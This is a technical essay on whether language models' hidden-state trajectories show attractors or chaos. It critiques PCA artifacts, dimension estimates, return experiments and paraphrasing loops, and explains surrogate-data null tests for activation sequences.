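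In a stress test, eight models continued a list of random names in texts of about 1,024 tokens. The dimension estimates ranged from 3.54 to 8.89, and their ranking of the models closely matched the ranking on a separate test of long text completion (rank correlation 0.952). But the highest estimate exceeds the Eckmann–Ruelle limit, which is 6.0 for 1,024 points. At a slope of 8.89, the largest distance in the fit is only about 1.6 times the smallest. The ranking can be informative, but 8.89 is not a reliable count of degrees of freedom.

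The evidence on hallucination is thinner and comes from one philosophy article with a long list of obscure scholars. Two Falcon3 models scored 6.68 and 8.49 and continued the list with several correct names. Five other models scored between 3.14 and 4.42. Du and Tanaka-Ishii classed all five as hallucinating, although the largest also produced two correct names. They suggest that a low value may indicate that a model is imitating the format of a text without recalling its content. Testing this would take many articles and a comparison with simpler signals, such as the probability each model assigns to the correct names.

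## What would show that a model has an attractor

Dimension estimates and recurrence plots describe where a recorded trajectory went. An attractor draws in every trajectory that starts close enough to it, including those that weren't recorded. A single recording, however long, can't show that a model has this property.

The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* require an attracting set A of a repeated map f to satisfy f(A) = A, which means that the map takes A exactly onto itself. They also require Liapunov stability, which means that states that start close enough to A stay close to it. For example, a point might move clockwise around a clock face, slow down as it approaches 12, and stop only at exactly 12. It ends at 12 wherever it starts, but if it starts just past 12, it first goes all the way around. Twelve o'clock is therefore not stable, although it would count as an attractor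 under the looser definition that Milnor proposed in 1985.

### Four observations that fall short

Researchers have reported attractors because states cluster by topic, steps get shorter, trajectories look alike in a plot, or generated text starts to repeat. A system without an attractor can show any of these patterns.

States can cluster by cosine similarity without any two of them moving closer together. For example, each state could have 101 coordinates, where one is +1 for texts about cooking and −1 for texts about law, and the other hundred are random numbers with variance 1. Each step doubles the topic coordinate and leaves the rest unchanged. Two cooking texts start with a cosine similarity of about 0.01. After eight steps, their similarity is above 0.99, and the similarity between a cooking text and a law text is below −0.99. Yet the distance between two cooking texts is still about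 14, and every state diverges to infinity.

Shrinking steps don't imply that a state is settling, though they are part of the basis for the "stable attractor" label given to CODI. If x starts at 1 and we repeatedly add 1/x to it, the steps keep getting shorter, but x grows without limit. After 5,000 steps, each step is only about 0.01 long, and x has reached 100. Whether steps shrink also depends on how we measure them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the raw distance between successive states grows in the later layers, while the angle between them narrows.

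Trajectories can look alike in a projection because they share a large common movement. Suppose each layer adds a vector that is the same for every text. The difference between any two texts' activations then stays constant across layers. If the added vectors are a hundred times longer than these differences, a two-dimensional plot shows all the texts following what looks like a single path, although the trajectories do not converge.

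Repetition doesn't require attraction either. A perfect riffle shuffle that keeps the top card on top restores a deck of 52 cards after eight repeats. If we swap two cards beforehand, the deck returns to the swapped order after eight shuffles and never reaches the original one. Every order lies on a cycle, and no order outside a cycle ever enters it. Text adds a further problem because two different texts can't be arbitrarily close. A small enough neighborhood around a cycle of texts contains only the cycle itself, so any such cycle trivially counts as an attractor. It is more useful to measure how many edited versions of the texts lead back to the cycle.

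### How principal components make random walks look purposeful

Many claims about attractors rely on plots of the first two or three principal components, but principal component analysis (PCA) can produce smooth curves from pure noise.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, explained why PCA plots of such walks look nearly the same. If a random walk has far fewer steps than the space has dimensions, the steps are almost at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two states is then proportional to the number of steps between them. These distances determine the shape of the path, so nearly all such walks have the same shape.

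To find that picture, let the rows of a matrix X be the states and the rows of R the steps. A matrix S that subtracts each row from the next gives SX = R. With steps of length 1 at right angles, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so XXᵀ = (SᵀS)⁻¹. Apart from one corner, SᵀS has 2 along its diagonal and −1 on either side, and for long walks its eigenvectors are waves. After subtracting the average state, the position at time t along the kth principal component of an n-step walk, and that component's share of the variance, are

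$$\mathrm{PC}_k(t)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),\qquad \rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first three principal components of the random walk hold about 61, 15 and 7 percent of the variance. The walk moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, and goes out and back along the second. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to these predictions.

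Adding a steady drift to a random walk changes little. The first component follows the drift, and the others behave like those of an ordinary random walk. Noise with a pull toward a centre also produces waves. That system does have an attracting point, because it would settle at the centre if the noise stopped. But in a high-dimensional space, the noisy state wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre, about seven step lengths if the pull removes 1 percent of the displacement at each step. A recording can therefore fail to show an attractor that exists, as well as suggest one that doesn't.

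Maxwell Shinn showed in 2023 that signals can produce similar "phantom oscillations" merely by being smooth or shifted slightly in time. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, compare this effect to a filter that keeps only low frequencies, which makes many different signals look the same. They also warn that jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations, can find rotations that don't exist.

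Time shifts between neurons produce these patterns. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same curve z(t), each shifted by a small delay or advance τ. Each response is then approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the curve's rate of change. PCA finds z and z′ as separate components although there is only one signal. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* shows that simulated neurons of this kind trace a horseshoe in the first two components. Units in a language model that respond at slightly different depths could produce the same shape.

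*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei, notes that phantom oscillations can be recognized because each principal component has its own frequency and lower-frequency components explain more variance. It argues that its own plots contain more structure than noise would produce, such as a split between even and odd numbers of protons.

The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* applies the warning to neural networks, where each layer adds to the previous state. In plots of activations by layer, people have interpreted one component as a behaviour that develops with depth and another as a behaviour that peaks in the middle layers, but the first two components of a random walk have the same shapes. A commenter adds that the curves can still be meaningful, because the turning point of the second component can mark the midpoint of a process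 that develops in stages.

### The curved path and the return experiment in *Transformer Dynamics*

Fernando and Guitchounts applied PCA to the 64 states that Llama 3.1 8B produces for the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In the first two components, individual passages and their average followed a consistent curved path. The path was also curved when a neural network was trained to compress each state into two numbers, but it straightened in later layers.

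A thousand independent random walks would not share one path, so the agreement between passages shows that the model's layers move different texts in similar ways. But the shared curve could arise without an attractor. If each layer added the same randomly chosen vector to every text, with a different vector for each layer, the shared path would be a 64-state random walk in 4,096 dimensions, which would appear as a smooth curve under PCA.

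They also report that individual coordinates of the residual stream resemble unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating paths that neighbouring states move away from. They plotted each coordinate against its rate of change across the layers and counted how many full turns the curve's direction made. The average was 10.74 turns, compared with about zero after they shuffled the order of the layers.

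A random walk gives almost the same number of rotations. Any quantity plotted against its rate of change tends to circle in one direction, because it moves right when the rate is positive and left when the rate is negative. If the rate at each point is half the difference between the next value and the previous one, the curve's direction for a Gaussian random walk turns by 90/√2, or about 64 degrees, per step on average. Sixty-four states allow 62 such turns, or about 11 full rotations. Shuffling the points while keeping each value with its rate gives about zero rotations for a random walk too. So the rotations aren't evidence of periodic orbits. A single coordinate out of 4,096 couldn't establish a periodic orbit anyway, because the complete state must repeat.

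The experiment on whether displaced states return is closer to what the definition requires. Fernando and Guitchounts took a grid of points, typically ten by ten, in the plane of the first two components. Using the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that," they replaced the state at a chosen layer with each grid point and plotted its path over the next 12 half-layer steps. States moved at layer 0 often ended far from the normal path, and those moved at layer 31 did even worse. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered better.

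According to the paper's abstract and discussion, the self-correction happens in the lower layers, which doesn't fit this description well. Layer 31 is the model's last layer, so it can hardly be used to test recovery, since almost no computation follows it. Even where the arrows point back toward the normal path, the states have not rejoined it by the end of the network.

The experiment also measures return in only two components, after setting the other 4,094 to their average values. A state can approach the normal path in the plot while moving away from it in directions the plot omits. Fernando and Guitchounts call the behaviour "akin to a pseudo-attractor" and acknowledge that such large displacements may not show how the model responds to subtle ones. They suggest adding noise or swapping activations between texts.

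### Concept attractors and steering

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) begins by showing that prompts about the same subject, such as Narnia or Star Wars, cluster together at particular layers of Llama 3.1 8B even when they share almost no words. The clusters are clearest at layer 24 for fictional worlds, layer 19 for programming languages and layer 27 for natural languages.

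Chytas and Singh explain this with iterated function systems. These are sets of maps that each shrink all distances by at least a fixed percentage. Applying the maps repeatedly to any bounded starting set leads to the same limiting set, which is the system's attractor. Chytas and Singh conjecture that the layers act like such a system for each concept. As support, they fit a shrinking linear map with a constant shift. Applying this map some number of times takes a concept's states at layer 0 approximately to its states at layer 24.

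However, the fitting procedure considers only maps that shrink distances, and one such map closely fits any tight cluster. It sends every state to the cluster's average, so its error is just the cluster's spread. A good fit therefore follows from the clustering and adds no evidence that the layers repeatedly shrink distances. Having several attractors is also a problem for this explanation, because a system that shrinks all distances has only one. The states for Narnia and Star Wars would end up in the same place. Chytas and Singh fit a separate map to each concept, but the model applies the same layers to every prompt.

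In practice, they use a concept's average hidden state as its attractor, at the layer where concepts are best separated. The states then continue through the remaining layers, and this measurement doesn't test whether they would stay near the average or whether displaced states would return to it. The averages are nevertheless useful in several tasks:

| Task | Use of the average vector | Result |
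|---|---|---|
| Withholding facts about chosen authors | Block an answer if its state is too similar to an author's average | On the largest set of authors, overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.67 to 19.54, and general usefulness from 62.67 to 61.34 |
| Removing toxic language | Subtract the toxic average at layer 16 | Toxicity fell from 71.60 to 37.66, and overlap with the reference text from 73.15 to 61.27 |
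| Translating program code | Add the target language's average at layer 19 | An AI judge scored it above simpler steering methods and trained classifiers |
| Describing images | Add the first step's state at every later step | Captions mentioned fewer nonexistent objects |
| Creating training data | Vary an example's average vector | A small Qwen model trained on the data scored 69.28 percent on yes/no questions, against 64.16 with ordinary sampling |

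Blocking answers by similarity requires only distinguishable clusters. The other results require only that later layers respond to a shift in a certain direction. For toxicity, a method that computes such a direction from paired examples, without assuming an attractor, scored 39.54 and preserved more of the text, with an overlap of 65.97. In the image task, the correction is meant to counter a drift away from the "visual attractor" as the description gets longer, but a state that drifts away without constant correction is not being attracted.

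Steering can create an attractor where none existed. Chytas and Singh describe steering as adding λ(y − x) to the rate at which a state x changes, where y is the target. Suppose a system moves away from zero at a rate equal to x. If we set y = 0 and λ = 2, the rate becomes x − 2x = −x, and the system settles at zero. The intervention succeeds because the push is strong enough, so its success isn't evidence that the system already had an attractor at zero.

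The two explanations differ in how the size and duration of a push should affect the model. If the concept has a basin (the set of starting states that lead to an attractor), the effect of a small push should fade, while one large push into another basin should have a lasting effect. If the vector is only a useful direction, the effect should grow steadily with the size of the push and fade after the pushing stops.

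Written text complicates this comparison because it preserves the effect of a disturbance. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes that correct and hallucinated answers have separate basins in the residual stream, and that the hallucinated one is harder to leave. It bases this partly on the finding that disturbing a single step corrupted a correct answer in 87.5 percent of cases. But once a model writes a wrong word, that word becomes part of the input to every later step. The error could persist for that reason even if the hidden states had no tendency to return after a disturbance. Restoring the original word while keeping the altered hidden state would help separate these explanations.

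### A test for return

A convincing test needs a rule that can run for as long as necessary:

1. State the map, the complete state and the proposed attractor A, and check that states in A stay in A.
2. Run the system from many starts, including ones unlike those that first suggested A.
3. Displace states in A by amounts that span several powers of ten, in random directions and in chosen ones, such as those that the Jacobians stretch most or that lead toward a different outcome.
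4. After each step, measure the distance to A in all coordinates and at all token positions.
5. Continue until the distance reaches the level of rounding errors or clearly stops shrinking.
6. Map the basin by recording which starts return at each size and in each direction, and find where they stop returning.

The distance in step 4 should be to the whole set A. If A is a cycle, a displaced state can return to it one step ahead of the undisturbed state, and the two will never meet.

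Chosen directions matter because random ones can hide an instability. Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates and each step halves a displacement in all of them except one, where it grows by 10 percent. A random displacement of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/64 in the unstable direction. Its total length changes as follows:

| Steps | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
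| Length | 1 | 0.067 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1.04 |

After 12 steps, about 95 percent of the displacement has disappeared, and a researcher who stopped there would report a strong return. After 44 steps, the displacement is back to its original size and still growing. A displacement along the unstable coordinate would have grown from the first step.

In an ordinary stack of layers, a researcher can displace states by many different amounts and measure distances in the full space. They cannot continue the run past the last layer. They also cannot check that A maps onto itself in the required sense, because each layer is a different map, or find the basin, because it depends on where states end up in the long run. For rules that change over time, mathematicians use pullback attractors, which describe where states would be now if they had started ever further in the past, but a stack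 of layers has no past before layer 0. Measurements on such a model can support a statement like "displacements of this size at layer 7 shrink by half by layer 19", with the units and directions specified.

Researchers can carry out the whole procedure on looped models with a fixed prompt. Jones's proofs of attracting periodic orbits in feedback loops are stronger evidence than any finite set of trials.

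### Paraphrasing loops

Researchers can also iterate a model on its text output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences and then paraphrase the results, for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two similar groups. In one example, the seventh and ninth versions began with "In this way" and the eighth with "In this manner".

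Wang and colleagues measured this alternation with a score called τ. They calculated the edit distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, scaled so that 0 means identical texts. They then averaged these distances over the run and subtracted the average from 1, so perfect alternation gives τ = 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. A direct paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, so a run would score 0.32 if texts two rounds apart differed by that much. A text that stopped changing would also give τ = 1, but the comparisons between all pairs of rounds show the alternation clearly.

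A high τ doesn't establish attraction. A rule that swaps "way" and "manner" wherever they occur gives τ = 1 for every text, yet different texts never converge. The models became increasingly confident in each new paraphrase, and the previous text became almost as easy to predict from the new one as the reverse. These findings are more informative than a high τ. The alternation also persisted under random changes of prompt, switching between four models, and higher sampling temperatures. It appeared in other reversible tasks, such as translating back and forth, with τ from 0.65 to 0.87.

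Wang and colleagues tried to disrupt the cycle by editing 5 percent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, inserting or deleting text lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The texts being compared are two rounds of edits apart, so the edits alone could lower τ by roughly 0.1 if the model preserved them. Synonyms lowered it by less, which suggests that the model undoes some of those changes. The other edits lowered it by about that much or more, so they don't clearly show that the text returns to the cycle.

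The instructions help determine the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from the current text, and the model can easily meet that requirement by returning to the text before it. When Wang and colleagues also required the new text to differ from that earlier one, the period changed from two to three. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) notes more generally that the experimenter chooses whether new text replaces the old, is appended to it or becomes a turn in a dialogue, so any attractor belongs to the whole loop and not to the model alone.

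An attractor needs a different definition when a model samples randomly, because the same text can lead to different next texts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which studies models that repeatedly revise their answers, identifies groups of similar answers that a model rarely leaves. It samples new revisions from answers inside a group and finds that, in almost every case, the next answer stays inside with a probability above 0.9. This tests whether answers stay in the group, but not whether nearby answers outside it move into it. If the probability were exactly 0.9 per step, the chance of staying for ten steps would be only 35 percent.

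Paraphrasing loops would allow a much fuller test. A researcher could let a loop settle, edit the text once, and then run the loop for a hundred more rounds to see whether it returns to the same two groups of texts. The edits could range from one synonym to a complete rewrite by a person, and repeating the runs at each size would give an estimate of the probability of return. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* notes that researchers had observed attractor-like behaviour in such loops but had not systematically measured how it responds to disturbances of different sizes.

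## Surrogate data and other null tests for activation sequences

Researchers can edit a paraphrasing loop and rerun it, but often they have only a finished recording of hidden states. They can still check whether something simpler than chaos or an attractor would produce the same numbers. To do this, they generate artificial sequences, which physicists call surrogate data, that share chosen properties with the recording but are otherwise random. They then compute the same statistic on the recording and the surrogate data.

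### How a surrogate test works

James Theiler and colleagues introduced the method in 1992:

1. State a null hypothesis, which is the uninteresting explanation to rule out.
2. Choose a statistic and all its settings.
3. Generate surrogates that obey the null hypothesis and otherwise resemble the recording.
4. Compute the statistic on the recording and on every surrogate.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the recording's value is more extreme than those of all the surrogates.

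If the null hypothesis is true, the recording is the same kind of sequence as the surrogates. With 19 surrogates, it then has a 1 in 20 chance of having the smallest value of the statistic, so rejecting the null hypothesis when it does gives a 5 percent test. A test that rejects for either the smallest or the largest value needs 39 surrogates to stay at 5 percent. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, recommend ranking the values over counting standard deviations, because many of these statistics don't follow a bell curve.

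The test can use any statistic that differs between the recording and the surrogates when the null hypothesis is false, even if it isn't a valid estimate of an exponent or a dimension. Prediction error often works well. For each state, the test finds the most similar states elsewhere in the recording, averages the states that came after them, and compares this average with the state that actually came next.

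Researchers have to choose the statistic before they look at the result. Suppose a researcher tests all 28 layers of a model at the 5 percent level and reports the best one. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 76 percent.

Failing to reject a null hypothesis doesn't prove it. Schreiber and Schmitz compared 1,560 monthly values of a climate index with 99 surrogates, and the prediction error for the real data was not the smallest. The process might be linear, or the statistic might miss the kind of nonlinearity present. They thought it most likely that the climate is nonlinear but that one monthly series captures too little of it.

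### From shuffling to phase randomization

The simplest null hypothesis is that the values are independent draws from one distribution, and its surrogates are made by shuffling the recording. It is usually too easy to reject, because most recorded quantities are correlated from one moment to the next. One example is noise in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random amount. As an earlier section showed, the logarithm of its forecast error rises by an average of 0.15 per step over the first five steps, although the noise isn't chaotic. In shuffled copies, the error is at full size from the first step and doesn't grow. A shuffle test would therefore reject the null hypothesis, and the 0.15 would look like evidence of chaos.

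Phase randomization preserves a sequence's autocorrelation, which is the correlation between values a given number of steps apart. The Fourier transform writes the sequence as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. The algorithm replaces the phases with random angles and adds the waves up again. It keeps the amplitudes, which determine the autocorrelation. The null hypothesis is now that the recording is linear Gaussian noise, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values and Gaussian random numbers. For the noise above, the surrogates' errors also grow by about 0.15 per step, so the test gives no reason to reject the null hypothesis.

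The logistic map gives a very different result. Its successive values have no linear correlation, so its phase-randomized surrogates are uncorrelated noise. With 1,000 values, a prediction from the nearest neighbour is typically off by less than 0.001 for the map and by about 0.5 for the surrogates.

Many recordings aren't Gaussian, and the reason can be trivial. Schreiber and Schmitz produced a series with dramatic bursts by cubing every value of a linear noise. Amplitude-adjusted surrogates allow for any such distortion, as long as larger underlying values always give larger measured ones. The algorithm has three steps:

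1. Replace the recorded values with Gaussian random numbers in the same rank order.
2. Randomize the phases of this Gaussian sequence.
3. Put the recorded values into the rank order of the result.

Swapping the recorded values back in slightly changes the autocorrelation, which can make the test reject the null hypothesis too often. In *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, Schreiber and Schmitz (1996) ran 300 tests on distorted linear noise that obeyed the null hypothesis. The test should have rejected it 5 percent of the time but did so 66 percent of the time. Their iterated algorithm starts from a shuffled copy of the recording and alternates between setting the amplitude of each frequency to match the recording and replacing the values, in rank order, with the recorded ones. About seven rounds brought false rejections down to the correct rate.

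A hidden state has many coordinates, and randomizing each one separately would destroy the correlations between them. Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, avoid this by adding the same random angle φ(f) to every coordinate's phase at frequency f:

$$\tilde X_j(f)=X_j(f)\,e^{i\varphi(f)}\qquad\text{for every coordinate } j$$

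Here X_j(f) is the Fourier transform of coordinate j. The correlations between coordinates depend only on differences between their phases, and the shared angle cancels out of those differences. The surrogates therefore have the same principal components as the recording, with the same variances.

| Surrogates | Null hypothesis | Kept | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Independent values | The set of values | All order in time |
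| Phase-randomized | Linear Gaussian noise | Autocorrelation | Nonlinear structure and the exact values |
| Amplitude-adjusted, iterated | Linear Gaussian noise with a fixed distortion | The set of values and, closely, the autocorrelation | Other nonlinear structure |
| Multivariate phase-randomized | Linear Gaussian noise in many coordinates | Correlations within and between coordinates | Nonlinear structure and the exact values |

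Tan, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, still teach the single-variable methods in this order.

All the Fourier methods treat the recording as if it repeated after its last value. If the two ends don't match, the jump between them adds high-frequency waves, and randomizing the phases spreads these over the whole surrogate. In one linear series of 1,500 points, this made the surrogates visibly rougher than the original. Schreiber and Schmitz fixed the problem by using a stretch of 1,350 points with matching ends. Luo and colleagues describe making surrogates without a Fourier transform, by adding the recording to a time-shifted copy of itself. The sum of two unrelated stretches of a linear process behaves like another stretch of the same process, but for a nonlinear process the sum is usually more complicated.

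### What a rejection leaves open

Rejecting linear noise is not evidence of chaos, because the test also rejects it for non-chaotic systems. In *Combining the ApEn statistic with surrogate data analysis*, LaViolette, Tolle and colleagues compared several standard systems with phase-randomized surrogates using approximate entropy, which measures how irregular a series is. They required the original series' approximate entropy to differ from the surrogate average by at least ten standard deviations.

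| System | Points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 8,192 | 300 |
| Non-chaotic map with a fractal attractor | 4,096 | 230 |
| Hénon map | 4,096 | 200 |
| Mackey–Glass equation | 4,096 | 5 |
| Mackey–Glass equation | 8,192 | 25 |

The non-chaotic map gave a larger gap than the chaotic Hénon map. The Mackey–Glass equation is nonlinear, but its series is smooth and nearly periodic, and it reached the threshold only when the recording was twice as long. A text of 3,000 tokens could easily be too short for this kind of test.

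The linear null hypothesis also requires the process to be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time. Schreiber and Schmitz gave a linear series a single large kick, and the test rejected the null hypothesis at the 1 percent level. One token with an unusually large hidden state could have the same effect. The statistics of activations may also change gradually, for example as a model's answer moves from restating a problem to calculation to a summary. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) warns against using the standard linear surrogates on such data. It also describes small-shuffle surrogates for data with trends, which move each value only a short distance. This keeps the trend but destroys the short-range order.

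Processing the data before the test can also create nonlinearity. Schreiber and Schmitz distorted linear noise in a way that the null hypothesis allows, then subtracted from each value the one five steps earlier. The differences rose slowly and fell quickly, and the test rejected the null hypothesis. Squaring the values can cause a rejection too. The step lengths that Duraipandian and colleagues used for CODI and COCONUT involve both subtraction and squaring. A fair test would randomize the hidden vectors, then compute step lengths from these surrogates.

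Periodic data cause a less obvious failure. *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times* (Theiler, Linsay and Rubin, 1993) examines recordings that stay correlated with their own distant past, such as a sine wave with added noise. Unless the recording contains a whole number of cycles, the Fourier transform splits the wave between neighbouring frequencies. When their phases are randomised, these components no longer add up to a steady wave, so the oscillation swells and fades in the surrogates but not in the original. A dimension estimate then distinguishes the original from the surrogates with high confidence, even though the original process is linear. Hidden states from a text that repeats a template could produce the same false result.

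A linear statistic can expose this error. A linear predictor should do equally well on a recording and on surrogates that match its linear properties, but it did better on the sine wave than on its surrogates. Dimitris Kugiumtzis recommends this kind of check in *Test your surrogate data before you test for nonlinearity*.

The size of a difference matters as well as its rank. In smoothed measurements of a white dwarf star's brightness, Theiler and colleagues found a gap of about four standard deviations between the data and the surrogates, but the dimension estimates never differed by more than 8 percent. They called the result "significant" but not very "substantial", and suspected that the long correlations had caused it.

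### Four nulls for the same brain recordings

Shuffling can mislead even when the statistic is an ordinary correlation. If two unrelated sequences each have 1,000 values, and each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.098. Shuffling one of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.032. A two-sided 5 percent test based on shuffled surrogates would find a relationship in more than half of these unrelated pairs.

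Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, compared four ways of randomizing real data. They recorded electrical brain activity from 121 people listening to a story, then used a linear decoder to reconstruct features of the speech, such as its changing loudness. To find out what correlation between the reconstruction and the real feature would arise by chance, they randomized the feature:

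| Randomization | Resulting chance correlations |
|---|---|
| Shuffling | By far the narrowest range, so the test rejects too easily |
| Circular shift, moving the end of the sequence to the front | Average above zero, because small shifts leave the sequences nearly aligned |
| Phase randomization | A broad, smooth range, but the surrogates lose the abrupt onsets of real speech |
| Pairing with speech from another part of the story | A single peak, with the natural variation of real speech |

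Geirnaert and colleagues stress that each method tests a different null hypothesis. They chose mismatched speech to test whether brain activity follows the speech a person is hearing more closely than other speech of the same kind. This method still assumes that the story's statistics stay roughly the same throughout.

Circular shifts also need long recordings. Loudness stays correlated with itself for about 2.5 seconds, so 100 independent shifts require more than four minutes of data. If a hidden-state measure stayed correlated for 50 tokens, a 1,000-token text would allow only 19 well-separated shifts, just enough for a one-sided 5 percent test.

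A circular shift can test a relationship between two sequences, such as whether a local divergence rate rises where the model makes mistakes. It can't test a single sequence's exponent or dimension, because it leaves the distances between states unchanged, and every state except one keeps the same successor.

### Nulls that suit hidden states

Linear noise is a poor model of a text's hidden states because words recur and their vectors form clusters, which phase randomization blurs. A test could therefore reject the linear-noise hypothesis because of these clusters alone, so controls that keep the words are more informative.

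Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, used such controls on 28 books. They replaced each word with a fixed vector of 300 numbers and found the first 20 principal components of each book. Along each component, they marked the 5 percent of words with the highest values and measured how unevenly these were spaced. Their burstiness score is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the average gap, which would be 0.975 if the marked words occurred independently.

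The original books scored higher than their shuffled versions in all 560 combinations of book and component, by 26 percent on average. In *War and Peace*, a component that contrasts physical action with moral reflection scored 2.02. Because each word has a fixed vector, shuffling does not change the covariance or the principal components, so the difference must come from word order.

Another control reproduced the long-range correlations in how common successive words are. It also scored close to 0.975, so those correlations don't explain the clustering of related words. Degli Esposti and Montemurro then noticed that, for 22 of the books, removing the most common words during their analysis had weakened the correlations more in this control than in the original text. Their corrected control accounted for only 2.4 percent of the original books' excess burstiness.

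They used fixed vectors because a language model gives a word a different vector in each context. With a language model, there are therefore two ways to shuffle. Shuffling the recorded hidden states keeps every vector and the covariance, and destroys only the order. Shuffling the words and running the model again keeps the words but produces new vectors, from a text unlike the model's normal input. Shuffling whole sentences is a compromise that preserves phrases and grammar.

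A researcher can test whether training produced a result by giving the same text to an untrained model, or to a trained one with the entries within each weight matrix shuffled. Unlike a new random initialization, shuffling keeps the sizes of the trained weights. If the statistic stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the model learned. It could still reflect real instability, because random networks can be chaotic too.

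Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham proposed another null test in 2017 for recordings from many neurons under many experimental conditions. Their surrogates match the recording's averages and covariances across time, neurons and conditions, and are otherwise as random as possible. For a language model, coordinates take the place of neurons, and prompts that of conditions. This test is suitable for the curved paths in principal-component plots.

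### Six latent steps and 64 half-layers

Most of these tests don't work on a single very short trajectory. Six latent steps allow only five circular shifts, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. Phase randomization of six steps has only two free angles and one choice of sign, which all 768 coordinates share. Shuffling gives 720 possible orders, but if each step has its own typical position, rejecting the null hypothesis of random order shows only that the steps differ.

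Phase randomization has 31 free angles when applied to the 64 states that Fernando and Guitchounts recorded in Llama 3.1 8B. However, a trajectory through the layers is far from stationary. Hidden-state norms usually grow with depth, and phase randomization would spread the large values over all depths. The method also treats the first state as if it followed the last, so it works poorly when the two differ greatly, as they do here.

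The solution is to test the whole set of prompts at once. A researcher averages the statistic over all prompts, then does the same for each surrogate set, which contains one artificial trajectory per prompt. A 5 percent test needs 19 surrogate sets, regardless of the number of prompts.

The swap suggested earlier for CODI and COCONUT, which exchanges vectors between problems at the same latent step, can supply the surrogate sets. But it also breaks the connection between steps of the same problem, which nobody doubts exists. Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogates are a stricter test because they keep the correlations between steps.

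For layers, a researcher could instead keep each trajectory's starting point but exchange the updates (the vectors that each layer adds) between prompts. If the model's layers pull different states together, the real trajectories should end up closer together than these surrogates. If the real trajectories don't end up closer, the shared path in a plot is not evidence of attraction.

With many prompts, even tiny effects become statistically significant. Over the 8,792 problems in the CODI and COCONUT study, an average difference of 0.03 standard deviations would be nearly three standard errors from zero. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference as well as its significance. They should also count problems, not vectors, as independent observations, because the six vectors for one problem are related.

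### Controls in the model studies

Several of the model studies used simpler controls. Fernando and Guitchounts shuffled the order of the layers before counting rotations, and later computed Jacobians for an untrained checkpoint. Aubry and colleagues also compared trained models with untrained ones. Jaca and colleagues compared their dimension curves with those of random vectors. Du and Tanaka-Ishii used the broadest set of controls, including shuffled words, randomized weights and random probability distributions.

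None of these controls was built to match the correlations between successive states, so they can't rule out correlated noise. This matters most for dimensions and exponents estimated from recordings, because correlated noise is known to distort those estimates. Jones computed his exponents from derivatives, so he didn't need a surrogate test to establish that they were positive.

Duraipandian and colleagues mainly compared CODI with COCONUT. Such a comparison can show that two models differ, but not what either would score by chance. Software can make it routine to test against chance. For example, the program in *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026), which looks for ring-shaped and doughnut-shaped attractors in brain recordings, includes a shuffle test.

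### A test for one sequence of 1,000 tokens

Suppose a researcher suspects chaos in the last-layer states of a 1,000-token answer. By the Eckmann–Ruelle rule, 1,000 states are enough to estimate a Lyapunov exponent only if the dynamics have a dimension of at most 3. The researcher could more realistically test whether similar states lead to similar later states to a degree that linear correlations, local wording and the untrained architecture can't explain.

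The test statistic is the error in predicting the state five tokens ahead, after projecting the states onto ten principal components computed from other texts. For each token, the test finds the ten most similar states at least 50 tokens away. The prediction is the average of the states that came five tokens after them. The score is the mean squared error divided by the total variance, and independent noise would score about 1.1. All settings should be chosen on other texts.

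Before testing, researchers should trim the sequence so that its ends roughly match, and compare the average and variance of its two halves. If the halves differ greatly, they should use a more uniform stretch. Every comparison should use the same stretch of text.

**Null hypotheses.** Generate 99 surrogates for each of these:

- *Linear noise.* Apply the iterated multivariate algorithm to the ten coordinates. A linear predictor should do about equally well on the recording and the surrogates. If it doesn't, fix the surrogates first.
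- *Local wording.* Shuffle the sentences of the text and have the model read each new version. Reading a text gives the same hidden states as writing it, apart from rounding, so the comparison is fair.
- *Architecture.* Shuffle the numbers within each weight matrix and have the resulting models read the original text. Compute each model's principal components from the same other texts.

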